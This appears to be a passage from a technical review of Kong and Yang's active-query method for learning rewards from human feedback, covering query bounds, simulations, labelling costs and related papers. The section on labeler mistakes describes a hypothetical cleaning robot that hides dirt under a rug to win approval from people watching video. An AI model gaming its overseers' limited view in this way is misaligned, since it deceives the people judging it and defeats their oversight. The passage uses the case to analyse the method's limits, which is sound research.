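Because this is only an upper bound, a saving may still be possible even though it is no longer guaranteed. The exponent also looks improvable. Kong and Yang choose Δ so small that almost every pair in the pool gets the right label, but a policy can still be ε-optimal if it meets a mislabelled pair in a fraction ε/H of its steps. Choosing Δ for this looser target would give growth of ε^(−2/α), or 100 instead of 10,000 in the example. This would need a proof, which they don't attempt.

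### What other results require

Wu and Sun (2024), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, restate a lower bound from *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* that shows how much of this growth is unavoidable. In the setting of that bound, an agent acts for T rounds and may ask in each round which of two actions is better. Its regret is its total shortfall against the best actions. Any algorithm that keeps its expected regret to order T^(1−p) on every problem must ask on the order of T^(2p) questions on some problem. Its average shortfall per round is then ε = T^(−p), so it asks about 1/ε² questions. For example, with a million rounds and p = 1/4, the average shortfall is about 0.03 and the agent needs on the order of 1,000 questions on some problems.

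Wu and Sun's own algorithm achieves this trade-off, up to other factors, for comparisons between whole trajectories in linear environments, with no margin. It requests a comparison only when reward models randomly sampled from its current distribution differ enough in how they compare the two trajectories. So an agent without a margin can still save questions, but it needs more of them to be more accurate.

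The lower bound doesn't contradict Kong and Yang. In the hard problem behind it, the gap between the best action and the others is itself about ε, so it narrows as the demand for accuracy rises. When the gap stays fixed at Δ, *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning* has an upper bound much like theirs, of order

A³ · dim² / Δ²

up to logarithms, where dim is the eluder dimension. Its version for tasks with H steps has an additional factor of H. The same paper also proves that, for any fixed gap, an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T needs at least on the order of A/Δ² questions on some problem once T is large. With a fixed gap, then, the count has no 1/ε² in it, and without one it does. (The match with Kong and Yang's setting is not perfect, because regret includes the mistakes an agent makes while learning, and their agent may make any number of mistakes while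 it explores.)

The gap condition in that paper is also easier to meet, because it only compares the best action with the other actions in the same situation, whereas Kong and Yang's margin covers every pair. Another theorem in that paper allows some rounds to have smaller gaps. If T_x rounds have a gap below x, the bound grows by a term of order T_x², so ten such rounds in a million add only about 100, ignoring other factors.

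In Remark 2, Kong and Yang compare their bound with standard reinforcement learning, which they say needs at least on the order of max(dim_R, dim_P)²/ε² observations of the reward, where dim_R and dim_P measure the complexity of the rewards and of the transitions. But their bound relies on a margin assumption that the standard bound doesn't make. Standard algorithms also record a reward at every step because doing so takes no extra effort, and they would need many of those steps to learn the transitions even if they knew all the rewards in advance. So the standard figure doesn't measure how many labels are needed to learn a reward function. Theorem 5 is a fairer comparison because it also assumes no margin. At α = 1, its query bound grows as 1/ε⁴, faster than the standard 1/ε², and depends on the complexity of the environment.

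## How much human oversight would this save in practice?

Kong and Yang report actual query counts for only one small simulation, in which a program answers the queries instead of a person.

### The simulation

Kong and Yang generate random tabular environments with two steps and 20 states. The agent has 10 actions at the first step and 3 at the second. The simulated person answers according to a linear response model with d = 5 features. The agent explores for 2,000 steps, asks its questions, and then plans. They compare it with a passive agent that picks its questions at random from the same exploration data, and average the results over 100 trials.

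With a margin of Δ = 0.05, the active agent needed about 70 queries to come within 0.02 of the best policy's value, and the passive agent needed about 200. An error of 0.02 means one good action lost in every 50 episodes. To come within 0.01, the active agent needed about 150 queries. Kong and Yang then fixed the number of queries at 100 and varied the margin. The average error fell from 0.05 at Δ = 0.02 to 0.02 at Δ = 0.05 and 0.005 at Δ = 0.1. This fits the theory, but they adjusted the margin by removing the states that violated it, so the environments with a larger margin also had fewer states to learn about.

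Kong and Yang compare the 150 queries with the 2,000 steps of exploration. But they chose the number of steps beforehand, and 20,000 steps would have made the ratio look ten times better without saving the person any work. Counting the different questions the agent could have asked is more informative. Every episode starts in the same state, so there are 10 state-action pairs at the first step and at most 20 × 3 = 60 at the second. A person could have labelled every pair once with at most 70 answers, which is about what the active agent used.

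The agent did reduce the need to repeat questions. At this margin, settling one of the hardest pairs by majority vote takes about 921 answers. The agent needed far fewer because the linear model let it combine answers about different pairs. That model was exactly right here because the program used it to generate the answers. The program also answered repeated questions independently, as the theory assumes.

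Theorem 1 does not guarantee any saving in this environment. With dim(F) = 5, dim(F)²/Δ² is 10,000 queries per step before constants and logarithms, which is more than the agent's whole pool. The agent did far better than this bound, partly because the theorem covers every label in the pool, while the simulation measures only the policy, which can be good even if some labels are wrong.

The environment is also easy to explore. Kong and Yang drew the transition probabilities at random, so every action can lead to every state, with an average probability of 5%. No state takes a precise sequence of actions to reach, and random queries cover most kinds of pairs fairly often. This probably explains why the passive agent needed only about three times as many queries as the active one, compared with 33 times as many in the earlier example with a rare type of pair.

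### What a question costs

Christiano and colleagues report that their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare two short clips. At that rate, the 130 queries that the active agent saves over the passive one would take about nine minutes. They estimated that 5,000 labels took roughly five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. In 2017 they already saw diminishing returns from reducing the number of labels further.

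Judgments cost far more in drug discovery, where checking a single candidate molecule takes weeks of laboratory work and thousands of dollars (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025, *Which Rewards Matter?*). Asking 130 fewer questions there would save well over $100,000.

Kong and Yang count every query as one, however long it takes to answer. The pairs with the largest bonus are those least like the pairs already chosen, so the person keeps facing unfamiliar situations. Christiano and colleagues found that people shown very short clips needed a while to understand what was happening. On the simulated robots, the agent also learned much less from comparisons of single frames than from comparisons of clips lasting a second or two, so it would have needed significantly more single-frame comparisons. Each of Kong and Yang's queries concerns a single state and action, so answering them may take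 more of the person's time than their small number suggests.

### When the person is wrong

A fairly modest number of extra labels can make up for random mistakes. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as labels from a script that knew the true reward. On one task they were better, because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. In the Atari games, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer scripted ones. Needing twice as many labels corresponds to a margin of 0.21 instead of 0.3 in Kong and Yang's bound.

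Kong and Yang's method does not correct mistakes that a person makes consistently. Suppose a person labels a cleaning robot's actions from video. When the robot pushes dirt under a rug, the floor looks clean, and the person answers "good" 90% of the time. By Kong and Yang's rule, this makes the action good. Both of their assumptions can hold, and 15 answers are enough to settle the label with 99% confidence. A consistent wrong answer is even easier to learn than a hesitant right one, because its probability is further from one half.

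The agent then plans to maximize its reward. If it can push dirt under the rug at each of 50 steps, it can collect the maximum reward of 50 while cleaning nothing. A second person who watches the same video will make the same mistake. Kong and Yang's theorem limits how many labels the agent needs, but it assumes those labels are accurate. To correct the mistake, someone would have to give the labeler better evidence, such as a view under the rug.

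Asking several people helps if their mistakes differ. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) collect right-or-wrong labels on single actions from several trainers and estimate each trainer's reliability. If a trainer is correct 80% of the time, a "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is right by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so three more "right" than "wrong" labels from such trainers raise even odds to 64 to 1. In tests with simulated trainers, agents learned faster on most tasks when they requested labels for the actions they were most unsure of. Unlike Kong and Yang's agent, these agents also receive rewards from the environment, which could expose a mistake that all the trainers share.

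A crowd fits Kong and Yang's model in one respect, because repeated questions get independent answers if each goes to a randomly chosen member. But the reward then becomes the majority's opinion, and the margin Δ measures how divided the crowd is. If 55% of members approve of an action, Δ can be at most 0.05, even if every member is certain. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tried five methods of learning a reward model on labels from crowd workers. None predicted the answers well, which they attribute to the workers' differing preferences.

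### Do chosen questions beat random ones?

Kong and Yang write that active querying does better than uniform sampling in practice, but the three papers they cite give much weaker support for this claim than its wording suggests.

Christiano and colleagues trained three neural reward models on different samples of the labels and asked about the clips on which the models disagreed most. They repeated the experiments with random questions, using 700 scripted labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. In some tasks, choosing questions by disagreement made performance worse. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used randomly chosen clips because the same disagreement measure had brought no improvement and slowed training. Only Lee and colleagues clearly support the claim, and mainly for harder tasks. Choosing questions by uncertainty helped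 their four-legged robot and generally helped with the harder manipulation tasks, but made little difference for the simpler walkers or for closing a drawer.

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, tested a rule nearly the same as Kong and Yang's bonus, which is exact for linear models. The rule selects the question whose answer has the highest variance, and in a linear model that is essentially the question with the largest bonus. They used a reward model whose uncertainty they could compute exactly, so their test didn't rely on disagreement among three neural networks, which is only a rough measure of what the agent doesn't know and could be blamed for the earlier results.

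Simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a script rated clips of their behavior. After 20 queries, a swimming robot fell short of the best policy by an average of 13.3 when trained with the highest-variance rule and 11.8 when trained with random queries. For a four-legged robot, the shortfalls were 17.2 and 15. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the rule didn't help. It spread its queries over the whole corridor, including parts that mattered little for improving the policy.

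The rule for choosing questions also matters. Zhou and Biyik compared three rules on 12 control tasks with 60 scripted comparisons each. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random questions for all five of their methods. Another rule, entropy, selects the question whose answer is hardest to predict. This can waste questions on cases where the person is simply undecided. If every plausible reward model predicts a 50% chance of either answer, entropy is at its highest, but the answer doesn't help distinguish the models. Information gain avoids this problem by subtracting the uncertainty that comes from the person's indecision. Kong and Yang's bonus also avoids it, because the bonus depends only on how much the candidate models differ. However, the reward models from all of Zhou and Biyik's active methods led to policies of about the same quality, even though some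 predicted the scripted preferences better than others.

Kong and Yang's method asks for all its human feedback before training the policy. In another experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start, and the agents often did badly. In Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going endlessly. However, their first clips came from an untrained policy, which presumably showed few of the situations that mattered later. Kong and Yang's exploration phase is meant to supply those situations, and the failure shows how much their method depends on it.

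### Which rewards does the agent need?

Kong and Yang's agent tries to label its whole pool correctly, which is often more than a single task requires. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that collects food for someone without knowing which foods the person likes. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so the robot needs to ask about only two of the four foods, the apple and the corn.

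Kong and Yang's method first samples several reward functions that fit the answers so far and computes a good policy for each. It then finds the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain and asks the question that should reduce this uncertainty most. In the corridor tasks, the shortfall after 20 queries dropped to 2.4 for the swimming robot and 2.2 for the four-legged one. The learned reward functions were accurate where accuracy affected the choice of policy, though not necessarily more accurate overall. On a suite of eight standard robot tasks with 1,400 comparisons, the method did better than random questions on average but worse on a few tasks.

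These savings required computing new policies after every answer, which raised the running time in the corridor tasks from 2 or 3 hours to about 40 hours. The person must also wait for each question, whereas Kong and Yang's agent can ask all its questions for a step at once. That agent can't concentrate on the plausible policies, because identifying them requires some answers first. Lindner and colleagues add that a reward model learned for one environment in this way may not carry over well to another.

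Chaudhari and colleagues study the same question with recorded data and a fixed labelling budget. Their agent treats every missing reward as zero. They found that the most useful rewards lie along the best paths and in places where the agent can return to a good path after a wrong step.

Finding the most useful states to label is difficult without already knowing the rewards. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 states out of 20. Adding the most useful state one at a time takes only 90 trials, but each trial requires someone to measure the resulting policy's true performance, which is also a form of oversight. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore also tried rules that don't need these measurements, such as labelling the states that occur most often in the data. Their success varied greatly between environments, and choosing states at random sometimes worked surprisingly well.

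### From labels to comparisons

Most practical systems ask people to compare two pieces of behavior, because people find it easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The algorithm in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which also explores before it asks, needs on the order of

κ² · d² / ε²

comparisons of whole trajectories, ignoring the horizon and the scale of the features. The factor κ is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the logistic curve that models the person's choice. It is large when one trajectory can be so much better than another that the answer is almost certain and reveals little about the size of the difference.

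As in Kong and Yang's result, the number of comparisons doesn't depend on the number of states, but without a margin it does depend on ε. In an environment with 20 states, 10 actions, five features and a maximum total reward of 2, an earlier algorithm that asked questions while exploring needed on the order of 22,000/ε² comparisons, and the new one needs about 2,300/ε². However, κ grows exponentially with the maximum total reward. Raising that maximum from 2 to 10 increases κ²d² from about 2,300 to about 12 billion.

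To avoid this, Kong and Yang also analyze comparisons of two actions in the same state. The exponent then contains only the most reward that a single wrong action can lose, which is usually much less than the total reward of an episode. But the person must judge how well each action would turn out if the agent acted perfectly from then on, which could be harder than watching two finished attempts and picking the better one.

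*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) lowers the bound to the order of κ · d³ / ε². With the same five features and a maximum total reward of 10, κd³ is about 2.8 million, compared with 12 billion in the earlier bound. The agent explores by planning for randomly sampled reward functions, which also avoids a search over pairs of policies that is generally too slow to carry out.

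A second version of their algorithm, which has a regret bound, collects pairs of trajectories and requests comparisons in batches. It starts a new batch only when the collected pairs would add enough information, and the number of batches grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. It selects the most informative comparisons from each batch and stops once they provide as much information as comparing every pair once would. This selection doesn't improve the worst-case bound. But in a test on balancing a pole on a cart, where a script again gave the answers, the agent matched one trained on the true reward and needed significantly fewer queries than it did without the selection.

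*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* studies language models and again assumes a margin, meaning that no pair of responses is an exact tie. The task is to predict which response people prefer in every pair from a pool. Like Mason and colleagues' algorithm, the new method queries only the pairs whose winner is still in doubt.

The gain can be large. Suppose a pool contains ten unrelated types of pairs, and people agree 90% of the time on nine of them and 55% of the time on the tenth. By Hoeffding's inequality, an agent that asks equally often about every type needs about 9,200 answers for 99% confidence on each. An agent that knew which type was difficult would need about 1,060. The method has to learn which type is difficult from the answers, so it can't fix all its questions in advance.

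In tests on real preference datasets, the method learned more than existing methods from the same number of labels, both in predicting preferences and in picking the best of several responses. These tests count labels, not the time people spend on them. People presumably take longest to judge near-ties, so the saving in working hours may be smaller than the saving in labels.
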